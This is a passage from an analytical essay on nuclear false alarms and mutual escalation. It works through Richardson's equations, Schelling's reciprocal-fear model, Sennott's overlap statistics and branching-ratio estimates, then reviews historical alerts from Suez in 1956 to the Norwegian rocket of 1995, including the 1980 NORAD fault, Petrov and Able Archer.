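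Every increase needs a new false alarm, so this is not a runaway, but it can still bring a loop with a low gain to a dangerous level. A partial ratchet is less severe. If A keeps half of its alert level between alarms, its peaks approach 2.67. If it keeps more than about 78 percent, they eventually pass 6. The danger depends on how far each side relaxes before the next alarm, so false alarms close together are more dangerous than the same number spread over a year.

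### What a crisis changes

A crisis can change several of these quantities at once. Officers who already expect an attack are likely to react more strongly to an ambiguous movement, which raises k and l. They are also less likely to dismiss a false alarm, so a and b fall. Forces on alert give the other side more aircraft to track and more radio traffic to interpret, which adds stray signals and raises g. Governments that fear losing their forces on the ground try to respond faster. According to Wilson, the head of the US Strategic Air Command was placing up to a third of his bombers on fifteen-minute alert by October 1957.

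The effects combine in a way that is easy to underestimate. The next table uses Richardson's equations with illustrative numbers and h = 0.

| Condition | Damping, a = b | Reaction, k = l | Stray signals, g | A's settled level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| More suspicion | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.96 |
| Less damping | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.05 |
| More stray signals | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.67 |
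| All three changes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2 | 10.67 |

Each change alone at most doubles A's settled level. Together they multiply it by eight, which takes it far past 6, although the loop is still mathematically stable. If damping fell a little further, to 0.7, it would no longer outweigh the reactions and the levels would not settle.

Shorter delays are not in the table because they do not change the settled level, but they allow more round trips while a false signal lasts. A faster check on the evidence would remove the false signal sooner, and a faster order to stand down would reduce the delay in damping. The effect of speeding up the process therefore depends greatly on which part a government speeds up.

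A crisis could also make people more careful. A president or general secretary who takes personal control may insist on confirmation before anyone acts, which would increase damping. The equations do not determine whether caution or suspicion would dominate. But they imply that calm behavior in peacetime is weak evidence of safety, since a pair of forces could have a settled level of 1.33 on an ordinary day and no safe level during a confrontation.

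### When mutual fears compound

These models assume that governments react in certain ways but include no reason why a sensible government would react that way. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling tried to derive mutual escalation from rational choice, and his first attempt failed. The full calculations are in Schelling (1980), which reprints the paper.

He began with a game between two players who both prefer peace. Peace is worth 1 to each, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. Each player also has some probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or an accident, and both players know both probabilities.

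If each player has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake, holding back is worth 0.64 to a player and attacking is worth 0.4. Both hold back, and the chance of a mistaken attack stays at 20 percent for each. If each has an 80 percent chance, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack at once. The threshold is 50 percent. If only one player is above it, the other attacks in self-defense, and the first player, expecting this, attacks too.

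In this game, the original risks alone determine whether an attack is justified. Fear does not build up gradually, because the players do not need to consider endless layers of what each thinks the other thinks. Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn.

He found a different result when fear changed the chance of a mistake. He imagined an armed homeowner meeting an armed burglar. If each becomes more nervous on seeing that the other is nervous, and a nervous man is more likely to shoot, the danger can grow even though neither decides to shoot.

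Rational players face a similar problem because they must trade off missed attacks against false alarms. If A thinks an attack by B has become more likely, A has a reason to make its warning system more sensitive and accept a greater chance of attacking on a false alarm. This makes A more dangerous to B, which then has the same reason to make its own system more sensitive.

Whether the fears converge depends on the size of these adjustments. Suppose that when B's chance of mistaken attack rises by one percentage point, A's rises by half a point, and B responds to A in the same way. The product of the two responses is 0.25, and the probabilities settle. If each side's probability rises by 1.2 points for every one-point rise in the other's, the product is 1.44 and the increases compound. Schelling's condition for stability is that this product be below 1, and the formula for the total effect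 divides by 1 minus the product, as G/(1 − L) divides by 1 − L.

If B makes its warning system more sensitive, A may also respond by making its own less sensitive. A then has less chance of surprising B, so a mistaken attack by A would do A more harm. If this concern is strong enough, it outweighs A's greater fear of B.

Even when the two sides' fears converge to a stable level, both sides are worse off than they could be, because each counts the protection it gets from a sensitive system but not the danger that its false alarms create for the other. Schelling calculated that if the two sides were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to have identical systems, they would do best with no warning systems. This result holds only if a successful surprise attack is worth less to each side than peace, and if both keep their agreement to go without warning systems. Schelling was not optimistic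 that they would keep it.

Wilson criticizes the model for having each side adjust as if the other's setting will stay where it is, even though it sees that setting change every time. Schelling's teacher, the economist William Fellner, had criticized the same assumption in a model of two competing firms, because firms repeatedly proved wrong would begin to doubt it. People might notice the pattern too. But a program that reacts to the current sensor reading without forecasting the opponent's reply would behave exactly as the model assumes, so the criticism has less force for simple automated systems than for governments.

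Foresight would not necessarily remove the danger either. Schelling also considered players who know how each other's warning systems work but cannot see their current settings. For these players, the settings at which adjustment would have stopped are still an equilibrium, with the same risk of mistaken war. They might reach these settings without the spiral of adjustments, but their warning systems would still be too sensitive.

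### Parameters that nobody has measured

The main limit of these models is that nobody has measured their parameters for real opposing forces. The values of k, l, a and b in this section are illustrative, as are those in the worked examples by Faria and Martynyuk. Schelling did not specify the function linking sensitivity to false alarms, and Wilson had to assume a simple form for it to draw a graph. Wilmes and van Waas ran their simulation over ranges of uncertain values. This can show how much each assumption affects the results, but it can't establish which assumptions are true.

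Measuring a loop gain would require records from both sides, showing what each could see, when it saw it and how it would have behaved without that information. One government's archive could show that its alert level rose after the other's, but both might have been responding to the same political event. Schelling also argued that a warning system's sensitivity depends partly on how long officers will wait to be sure and what risks they will accept in an emergency, and an inspector cannot see either by examining the equipment.

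The absence of nuclear war does not provide the missing numbers. According to Wilson, the economists who trained Schelling took the economy's fairly steady activity as proof that it was stable. A similar inference about nuclear forces would apply only to conditions that have occurred, and the two sides' settings could be different in the next crisis.

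## False-alarm statistics and the chance of a chain of alerts

Nobody has measured the loop gain between two opposing forces, but the United States used to release counts of the false alarms that could start a disturbance. Linn Sennott used them in her chapter in Gromyko and Hellman to estimate how often two false alarms would overlap by chance. From 1977 through 1984, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which runs the American missile warning center, recorded 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, an average of 144 a year. The government then stopped releasing the figures, and no Soviet figures were available.

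Each of the 1,152 was a Missile Display Conference, in which duty officers at the main command posts discuss a reading that might be a launch. If the evidence holds up, they call a Threat Assessment Conference with more senior commanders, the last step before a Missile Attack Conference. Officers also hold display conferences for routine reasons. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War?* counts 3,703 routine ones from January 1979 through June 1980, another 148 called because the displays seemed to show a possible attack, and five Threat Assessment Conferences. Sennott's figures evidently include conferences like the 148 but not the routine ones.

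### How often two false alarms overlap

Sennott thought a single false alarm was unlikely to start a war, since officers cleared almost three a week. She worried about a second alarm arriving before they had resolved the first, because each would seem to confirm the other. She used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to study this risk. In her model, alarms are customers who arrive at random, the command system is a single clerk, and an overlap occurs when a customer arrives while the clerk is busy. The average time to resolve an alarm was not public. Reports put the usual minimum at one minute, and at least one alarm had lasted six, so she used the midpoint, 3.5 minutes.

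At that rate officers spend 504 minutes a year, or about 8.4 hours, with an alarm open. This is just under 0.1 percent of the year, so each new alarm has about one chance in 1,040 of arriving while another is open. With 144 alarms a year, the result is 0.138 overlaps a year, or one about every seven years. If λ is the number of alarms a year and T is the time to resolve one, measured in years, then

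expected wait for an overlap = 1 / (λ² × T)

Sennott's results show that doubling the false-alarm rate quadruples the number of overlapping alarms. This happens because there are twice as many first alarms, and a second alarm interrupts each of them twice as often.

| False alarms a year | Overlaps per century | Average wait for an overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 1,500 years |
| 50 | 1.7 | 60 years |
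| 100 | 6.7 | 15 years |
| 150 | 15 | 6.7 years |
| 200 | 27 | 3.8 years |
| 300 | 60 | 1.7 years |

The assumed resolution time matters less. At 144 alarms a year, the wait is about 25 years if each alarm takes one minute to resolve and about four years if each takes six minutes.

The number of alarms also varies widely from year to year. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives annual counts from 43 to 255 for 1977 to 1983. The expected wait for an overlap is 81 years at the lowest count and 2.3 years at the highest. Busy years raise the average overlap rate more than quiet years lower it, so applying the formula to each year separately gives one overlap every 5.8 years. Clustering within a year also makes overlaps more frequent. If half of a year's 144 alarms came in a single month, overlaps would occur about every 2.2 years.

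### What an overlap would mean

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's thesis, raised this objection to an earlier study by Sennott and the computer scientist Brian Crissey. Marsh defined a false alarm as a display showing missiles heading for defended territory when there are none. By that definition, NORAD had six false alarms from 1978 to 1980 and none in the following years. At two a year, Sennott's formula gives one overlap in about 38,000 years.

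Marsh also said that the number of display conferences had risen because new sensors were more sensitive and needed testing, the Soviet Union was launching more test missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the rules for convening a conference. The counts therefore partly reflect American procedure.

Sennott argued that the less serious alarms might be the most dangerous, because there are thousands of them a year and the number of overlaps grows with the square of the rate. But the Crimson's count includes about 2,470 routine conferences a year. If each took 3.5 minutes, about 40 pairs a year would have overlapped, evidently without serious trouble. Even at Sennott's own rate, about one overlap should have occurred during the eight years her data cover. An overlap alone is therefore not enough to cause serious trouble.

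Her calculation leaves out two things that would make a disaster less likely. The two alarms have to look like parts of one attack, with compatible places, times and types of missile, and the officers who review them have to be convinced. Suppose, for illustration, that one overlap in ten looks like a single attack and that officers correctly reject nine in ten of those. The expected wait then rises from seven years to about 700.

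That protection depends on human judgment. A report to the US Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, quoted in *‘Launch On Warning’* (Schaefer, 1981), concluded that false alerts would happen again and that the people running the system would have to recognize them. In a crisis, people may connect events that have little in common. Borning recounts that during the Suez crisis of 1956, American commanders received four alarming reports in one night, including one of unidentified jets over Turkey that turned out to be swans. One general reportedly feared that the reports together might set off NATO's war plan.

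### When satellite and radar must agree

The two-sensor requirement, known as dual phenomenology because satellites and radars detect different physical effects, gave the American system a more formal protection against coincidence. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud might trigger a satellite's heat sensor, but it would not produce a radar track.

Sennott calculated how often this requirement would fail by chance. In her model, it fails if a false radar alarm begins while a false satellite alarm is still unresolved. The expected time until this happens is 1 / (λₛ × λᵣ × T), where λₛ and λᵣ are the rates of false satellite and radar alarms and T is the time it takes to resolve a satellite alarm. With 100 of each alarm a year and a T of 3.5 minutes, the expected time is 15 years. Doubling one rate halves it, and doubling both reduces it to 3.8 years.

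Not all of these failures would be convincing. By Marsh's timetable, radar would detect a land-based missile about 5 to 10 minutes after launch and a submarine-launched missile after 2 to 5 minutes. A false radar signal almost immediately after a satellite alarm would come too early for a land-based missile. Sennott's model includes such signals anyway, so 15 years probably underestimates the wait for a coincidence that would look like a real attack.

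In a crisis, warnings from both satellites and radar may no longer be required. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, meaning its general assessment of whether an attack was likely. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. If intelligence already pointed to an attack, a single false alarm from either type of sensor could supply the second sign. With 100 satellite and 100 radar false alarms a year, the two-sensor rule fails by chance once in 15 years, but a 30-day crisis would bring about 16 false alarms, any of which could supply that second sign. NORAD also considered treating the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

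### How coupling changes the odds

Sennott assumed that false alarms are independent, so that one does not make another more likely. She noted that this assumption was conservative, because clustered alarms would overlap more often. An account published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, points out that an adversary's response can seem to confirm the alarm that caused it. Coupling between adversaries is therefore a reason to expect clustering.

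Let p be the chance that an alarm provokes a visible response from the adversary before officers resolve it. The number of overlaps a year is then roughly

λ × (λT + p)

In Sennott's example λT is slightly less than 0.001, so even a p of one in a thousand would double the overlaps. If p were one in a hundred, they would rise from 0.138 a year to about 1.6. Reducing false alarms would also help less, because halving their rate removes three-quarters of the overlaps that happen by chance but only half of those that the adversary's reaction causes.

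In peacetime, p is probably tiny for most display conferences, because officers talk for a few minutes and nothing changes outside the command post. During the 1980 alert, bomber crews started their engines, but officers canceled the alert before the Soviets had much time to respond. A crisis alert can last for days. American forces stayed at a raised alert level for 30 days during the Cuban Missile Crisis, long enough for almost any Soviet reaction to become visible while the reason for the American alert was still unresolved.

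If the Soviet Union dispersed its bombers in response to an American alert, the dispersal could affect American strategic intelligence, but radar would not show a missile in flight. The dispersal therefore could not satisfy the two-sensor rule by itself. Under the practice that Blair describes, however, it could count as one of the two signs NORAD needed, with a false sensor reading as the other.

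### Chains of alerts

A different calculation follows a chain of alerts instead of a single overlap. The *branching ratio*, n, is the average number of further alerts that one alert directly sets off. One alert leads on average to n more, those lead to n², and so on. If n is below 1, the average number of alerts in the whole chain, including the first, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + ... = 1 / (1 − n)

This resembles the sum for loop gain, but it counts separate alerts instead of measuring how high an alert level rises. It also leaves room for luck, since an alert that sets off half of another on average will usually set off none and occasionally several. Suppose the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events. The chance that a chain contains exactly k alerts is then

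P(k) = e^(−nk) × (nk)^(k−1) / k!

For n = 0.5, the chances of one to five alerts are 0.607, 0.184, 0.084, 0.045 and 0.027. They add up to 0.946, leaving about a 5 percent chance of six or more. The values of n in the table are illustrative, since nobody has estimated the branching ratio for real nuclear forces.

| Branching ratio n | Average alerts in a chain | Chance that the first alert sets off no others | Chance of six or more alerts |
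|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 0.007% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 50% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 27% |

Even at a branching ratio of 0.9, more than half of all chains stop after one or two alerts. The average is ten because a few chains are very long. A government that has seen only a handful of alerts come to nothing cannot tell from them whether its branching ratio is 0.5 or 0.9.

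A longer record is more informative. If two serious alerts a year each started a chain, a ratio of 0.9 would produce a chain of six or more alerts about every two years, a ratio of 0.5 would produce one about every nine years, and a ratio of 0.1 would produce one every nearly 7,000 years. There is no public record of such chains recurring every few years, so either the ratio in calm periods was well below 0.5 or the other side did not notice most alerts. We can infer little from this about a crisis, when the ratio could be much higher.

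When n is above 1, the average chain length is infinite, but many chains still die out. At n = 1.2 about 69 percent do, so the chains from three separate alarms would all die out almost a third of the time, even though the system could produce a runaway chain. The calculation also assumes that n stays constant throughout a chain. In practice, each alert might make officers more ready to believe the next, or a long series might make them suspect a mistake.

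### Models that separate calm from crisis

Later models estimate the chance of *inadvertent nuclear war*, in which a country launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) considered a long crisis in which both superpowers had adopted launch on warning. They concluded from the NORAD data that about half of such crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

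A simple calculation shows how such a high figure can arise. Suppose a crisis lasts 30 days and display conferences occur at their average rate, so there are about 12. Suppose also that they take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve and follow the exponential pattern that Barrett and colleagues assume, so the share still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5).

| Minutes available for a decision | Alarms still unresolved | Chance of at least one in the crisis |
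|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 99% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 49% |
| 15 | 1.4% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 4% |

An unresolved alarm would still cause a war only if leaders chose to launch. Submarines near an enemy's coast matter so much in these models because they leave less time to resolve an alarm. In the table, increasing that time from 10 minutes to 20 reduces the chance of an unresolved alarm by a factor of 13.

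Barrett and colleagues added the chance that a crisis occurs and the possibility of a mistaken launch in calm periods. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to an accident, and ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges of values. Their main inputs appear in the article and its *Appendix and Supplement* (2013).

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
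| Display conferences, each country | 43 to 255 a year | US data for 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessments, each country | None or two a year | US data for 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Mainly the Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Chance that leaders launch after a top-level false alarm in calm | Anything from 0 to 1, averaging one-third | One Russian case in 1995, with no launch |
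| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 1, averaging one-half | No cases |

The average estimate was a 2 percent chance of inadvertent war each year, and the median was 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 percent and 7 percent. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm periods, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

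Crises therefore account for about half of the average risk, although under these inputs the two countries are in crisis for only about 14 hours a year on average. An hour of crisis is several hundred times as risky as an ordinary hour. The figures also imply, very roughly, that a third of crises would end in a mistaken launch. The Cuban crisis did not end in one, but a single peaceful outcome is weak evidence against a one-in-three chance.

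None of this includes feedback between the two sides. Barrett and colleagues treat the chance of a crisis as an outside input and say that their model does not address escalation or de-escalation during a crisis. They also assume that false alarms arrive independently. By their account, Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of an unresolved alarm once a crisis had begun. That estimate also seems to leave out the adversary's response.

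Marsh describes one model, by the mathematician Bereanu, that does connect the two sides. It links American warning to American launch, American launch to Soviet warning, and Soviet warning to Soviet launch. Marsh objected that the links were not automatic, because people had to decide whether to launch after a warning. The model also lets one side affect the other only after a launch, so it leaves out earlier changes in readiness, such as crews starting engines, that could make each side more suspicious before any launch.

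### What guessed inputs can show

*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* objects that all such estimates are largely intuitive and range from zero to certainty. The most important guess in the model by Barrett and colleagues is how leaders would behave. The researchers had no cases from a crisis to go on, so they treated every probability of launch as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 percent. If the true chance were 1 percent, the crisis estimate would be about 50 times too high.

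Barrett and colleagues' estimate for calm periods responds differently to the number of false alarms. The model uses the number of past threat assessments to estimate how likely the next one is to reach the highest level. With fewer false alarms, there are fewer recorded cases of officers dismissing them, so this estimated chance rises. A rough calculation with average values gives a risk of about 0.9 percent a year, and halving the number of threat assessments barely changes it. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this effect, which comes from their statistical method and is not evidence that reducing false alarms would leave the world no safer.

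Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an annual risk above about 8 percent, so the historical record is not enough to settle how likely such a war is. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, put the expected probability of nuclear war in the 66 years after 1945 at more than 50 percent, or about 1 percent a year. Barrett and colleagues cite a similar figure by the engineer Martin Hellman. This agreement is weak evidence because Lundgren's estimate covers three routes to nuclear war and Hellman's covers all of them, while the model by Barrett and colleagues covers only one and takes its crisis probability from Hellman.

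The best defense of these models is that they can show which inputs matter even when the final number is unreliable. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that tracing the sequences that could lead to war may reveal paths that would otherwise be overlooked. Barrett and colleagues found that the results depended strongly on decision times, the number of threat assessments, whether an attack seemed to come from submarines, and whether leaders would launch. Uncertainty about nuclear terrorism made much less difference. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could be sure the other had done so, the median annual risk fell from 0.9 percent to 0.3 percent. That comparison is more believable than either number because the same guesses about leaders affect both.

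But this kind of analysis can rank only the inputs that a model contains. Barrett and colleagues also found that the risk would fall by about half if both countries lowered their alert levels half the time and neither could reliably detect the change. If the changes were visible, each return to full alert could be a new danger sign, and a model that leaves out the adversary's reaction could not show whether that would cancel the benefit.

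## The historical record of nuclear alerts

Statistical models mostly leave out how an adversary responds to an alert, so the best evidence comes from past alerts. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, Bracken interpreted several of them as the product of tight coupling. Two parts of a system are tightly coupled when a change in one quickly produces a change in the other, with little time for anyone to notice and step in. Bracken considered the shift from loose to tight coupling the greatest change in nuclear forces in the twenty-five years before he wrote.

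Bracken described this shift at two levels. Within each country, the warning system became part of the command of the weapons, so one mistaken message could mobilize bomber crews and missile bases within minutes. Between the two countries, satellites and listening posts improved until each side could detect the other's alerts almost at once. A commander who saw an alert might not know what it meant, but the possible consequences were so serious that he had to take precautions anyway. Bracken concluded that in some respects the two forces had combined into a single system.

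Bracken thought a single fault was much less likely to cause a war in the 1980s than twenty-five years earlier, because each new layer of warning had brought new checks. He worried about several disturbances occurring close together while forces were already on alert. Going on alert removes some of the checks that slow a force down, so he expected the coupling to tighten as the alert level rose. On this view, most alarms should die out in calm periods, but they may not above some level of alert.

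### The comparison with 1914

Bracken used the summer of 1914 as his example of what happens above that level. During the previous decade, Europe's general staffs had worked out interlocking mobilization plans while the public and elites remained complacent. In his account, the chain reaction began with the decision to mobilize, not with the assassination in Sarajevo. Governments issued thousands of orders, and the armies' alerts could move Europe toward war but not back. Eventually, leaders felt they were choosing between striking first and striking second.

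Historians disagree about how far the leaders of 1914 lost control. Marc Trachtenberg, among others, has argued that they understood that mobilization would mean war and were not simply swept along. If he is right, 1914 is better evidence about governments accepting a war than about alerts producing one. Mobilization also differed from a nuclear alert in that Germany's plan required its army to attack almost as soon as it mobilized, whereas a bomber crew can wait on alert for weeks and then stand down. The comparison makes Bracken's mechanism plausible, but only the nuclear cases can show whether it operated between the superpowers.

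### Eight alerts and false alarms

For each of eight episodes, the table shows what one side detected and did, whether the other side saw that action, and how it responded.

| Episode | What one side detected | What it did | Did the other side see it? | How the other side responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1956 | US commanders received four reports of Soviet or unidentified military activity | Turkey put its air force on alert; the White House reaction is not fully known | Unknown | Unknown |
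| October 1973 | The US saw a Soviet threat to send troops to Egypt | Raised its forces worldwide to a higher alert level | Yes | No matching alert |
| April 1978 | The US tracked two Soviet missile submarines near its coast | Raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed aircraft | Apparently | The submarines withdrew |
| November 1979 | US computers showed a simulated attack as real | Ten fighters took off and bases went to higher alert | Unknown | None known |
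| June 1980 | US displays showed missiles that did not exist | About 100 bomber crews started engines | Quite possibly | No visible rise in readiness, according to the Pentagon |
| September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system reported several US missiles | Officers judged the alarm false | Probably nothing to see | None |
| November 1983 | The Soviet Union watched the NATO exercise Able Archer | Armed and readied air units in East Germany and Poland | Partly | No real increase in US readiness |
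| January 1995 | Russian radar detected a rocket from Norway | Generated an alarm that apparently reached Moscow | Only press reports, as far as is known | None |

On November 5, 1956, Britain and France were attacking Egypt at Suez, an uprising was under way in Hungary, and Moscow had just proposed to the White House that they take joint military action at Suez. That night, the American military headquarters in Europe received reports that unidentified jets were over Turkey and that the Turkish air force had gone on alert. Other reports described a hundred Soviet MiG fighters over Syria, a high-flying British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. Only the MiGs could have reached a bomber at that altitude, so the reports of the fighters and the downed bomber seemed to support each other.

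Apart from the swans over Turkey, most of these reports had some basis in fact. A smaller group of MiGs was escorting the Syrian president home, the bomber had come down with mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise. Bracken points out that officers took the coincidence as evidence that the events were related. The Turkish alert also shows how a response can become part of the warning. Turkey was reacting to the swans, but the American headquarters received its reaction as another sign of trouble. This was a small part of the feedback loop, and it occurred within a single alliance without any Soviet response.

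### Alerts that governments meant the other side to see

The alert of October 1973 came during a real confrontation. Near the end of that month's Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned President Richard Nixon that the Soviet Union might send troops to Egypt on its own. Soviet airborne divisions were already on alert. American officials raised their forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, the third-highest of five readiness levels. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's meetings, later recalled that some participants wanted a military response but that Brezhnev preferred not to answer the alert.

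This is probably the clearest example of leaders refusing to escalate. Both sides had forces on alert, each could see some of what the other was doing, and a crisis gave them reasons to expect the worst. A rule that matched the other side's alert level would have raised Soviet readiness that night. But the explanation for why Soviet readiness did not rise depends heavily on one participant's memory.

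The submarine episode of April 1978 ended in withdrawal. The American response may have seemed limited because, as Bracken notes, the Soviets could see in peacetime that only the bombers were active and that American submarines in port were not. The bombers' dispersal therefore showed that the United States had noticed the submarines but was not preparing its whole force. On a general alert, every part of the force would be moving, and the Soviets would no longer see any sign that the response was limited. The episode supports the first half of Bracken's thesis, that peacetime alerts tend to die out, but it cannot test the second half.

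### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, a NORAD computer processed a test tape of a simulated attack while it was connected to the live warning system. The resulting alert lasted six minutes. Ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada.

The next major false alarm, according to Borning, began at 1:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, when a display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more missiles. The officers called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack, and the screens cleared. Then the display showed land-based missiles, and a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

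The fault was in the equipment between the sensors and the people reading the displays. NORAD's computer constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. When a chip failed, random digits replaced the zeros. The system did not use any of the standard error-detection methods on these messages.

While the senior duty officers compared what they were seeing, the bomber crews were starting their engines and a command aircraft was taking off in Hawaii. The officers soon canceled the alert, but by then it had produced activity that another country might detect. NORAD left the equipment as it was to try to find the fault, and three days later the same error sent the crews to their aircraft again. The first false alarm did not weaken the initial response to the second, probably because a bomber caught on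 the ground would be destroyed and starting its engines had few drawbacks.

Pentagon officials reported no discernible rise in Soviet readiness after June 3. When reporters asked Assistant Secretary of Defense Thomas Ross whether such an alert could set off escalating responses, he declined to answer. At a later press conference, officials could not promise that another false alarm would not set off such responses. The Soviets may have shown no visible response because they did not see the engines start, or because they saw them and waited. They may also have responded in a way that American intelligence missed. In 1983 it missed, or at least failed to recognize, a Soviet change of readiness for about a week.

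### Why Soviet false alarms stayed inside the chain of command

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that Soviet procedures made an immediate reaction to a warning less likely. In peacetime, Soviet nuclear weapons could not physically carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for such an order. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone ordered retaliation. The Soviet Union also kept no nuclear-armed bombers in the air or on the runway.

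The Soviet Union had practical reasons for this patience. It had no radars close to the United States, so confirmation of an attack would leave little time for a decision. Planners also expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, during which they could raise readiness. They designed the force to absorb a first strike and believed that enough missiles would survive to retaliate, so they had less reason to react to a radar report. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

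This system produced its best-known false alarm on the night of September 26, 1983. Computers processing satellite data reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which changed the message to "missile attack". The alarm went automatically to the headquarters of the early-warning army and apparently on to the General Staff. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite center, had his crew check the equipment. They found no malfunction but could not see any launches in the satellite's visual picture, and Petrov reported the alarm as false. Investigators reportedly found later that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

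Petrov rejected the warning despite a siren, a red screen flashing a launch alert, and a report that gave the attack the "highest" confidence (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*). He later put the odds of a real attack at about even. He doubted that the United States would attack out of the blue or begin a nuclear war with so few missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier, was unreliable.

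Podvig considers the standard account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, exaggerated. He found no evidence that the higher command centers were ready to treat the alarm as real, and thinks they would probably have recognized it as false. The most serious step they could have taken was the preliminary command, which was not an order to launch. Podvig seems right about the likely outcome, but his argument depends on the procedure working as designed during an unusually tense autumn. A preliminary command would also have removed one of the main barriers to a launch.

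Other Soviet false alarms went just as far up the chain of command. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The computer sent an alarm of an attack from China to every higher command center, including the General Staff. The early-warning army canceled it about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In March 1979, a similar site processed the path of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack. Officers did not begin the retaliation procedure in either case.

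The Norwegian rocket of January 25, 1995, was real but harmless. Scientists launched it toward the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere, and it rose about 1,500 kilometers, into the view of a Russian early-warning radar. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal through which he could send the preliminary command. Podvig doubts that he used it, because no disinterested source with knowledge of the system confirmed the claim and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin only after the event.

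### RYaN and the exercise of November 1983

In 1981 the KGB began RYaN, an unusually broad effort to find early signs of a Western nuclear attack. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Most of what the West first learned about RYaN came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for British intelligence. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, RYaN included a computer model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the model estimated that Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power by 1984.

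RYaN seems to have created feedback within the Soviet side. Gordievsky said that the London office did not believe an attack was coming and at first ignored Moscow's requests for evidence. Once it saw that Moscow was serious, the office sent reports that he later thought might have increased the fear there. If so, headquarters was treating reports it had prompted as independent evidence. Officers could create this feedback simply by sending their superiors what they had asked for, without any action by NATO or fault in a computer.

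Able Archer was NATO's annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it concluded a larger series of exercises that included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. During Able Archer, staffs simulated the move from normal readiness to general alert, and some aircraft taxied out carrying realistic dummy warheads. Soviet intelligence was thus watching NATO practice the steps that would precede a real attack.

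A memorandum by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, describes what his staff could see of the Soviet response. The State Department reprinted it in an *Editorial Note* to its documentary history of the Reagan years. On the morning of November 5, Perroots read that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert since the evening of November 2. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it ready to fly within 30 minutes. If the order applied throughout the Soviet air force in East Germany, at least 108 aircraft were involved. One squadron asked permission to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem, which made analysts suspect it was carrying weapons it had never loaded before.

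Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces. Perroots advised him to watch and wait, because there was not enough evidence to justify raising it. A few days later, the Soviet air units returned to normal.

Perroots did not learn until December that Soviet air units in Poland had also gone on alert, and that the alert had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The Soviet units had also secretly stopped routine flying. American analysts missed this for about a week, partly because a weekend and a Soviet holiday seemed to explain the lack of flights. Perroots wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised had he known all this.

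### How serious was the war scare?

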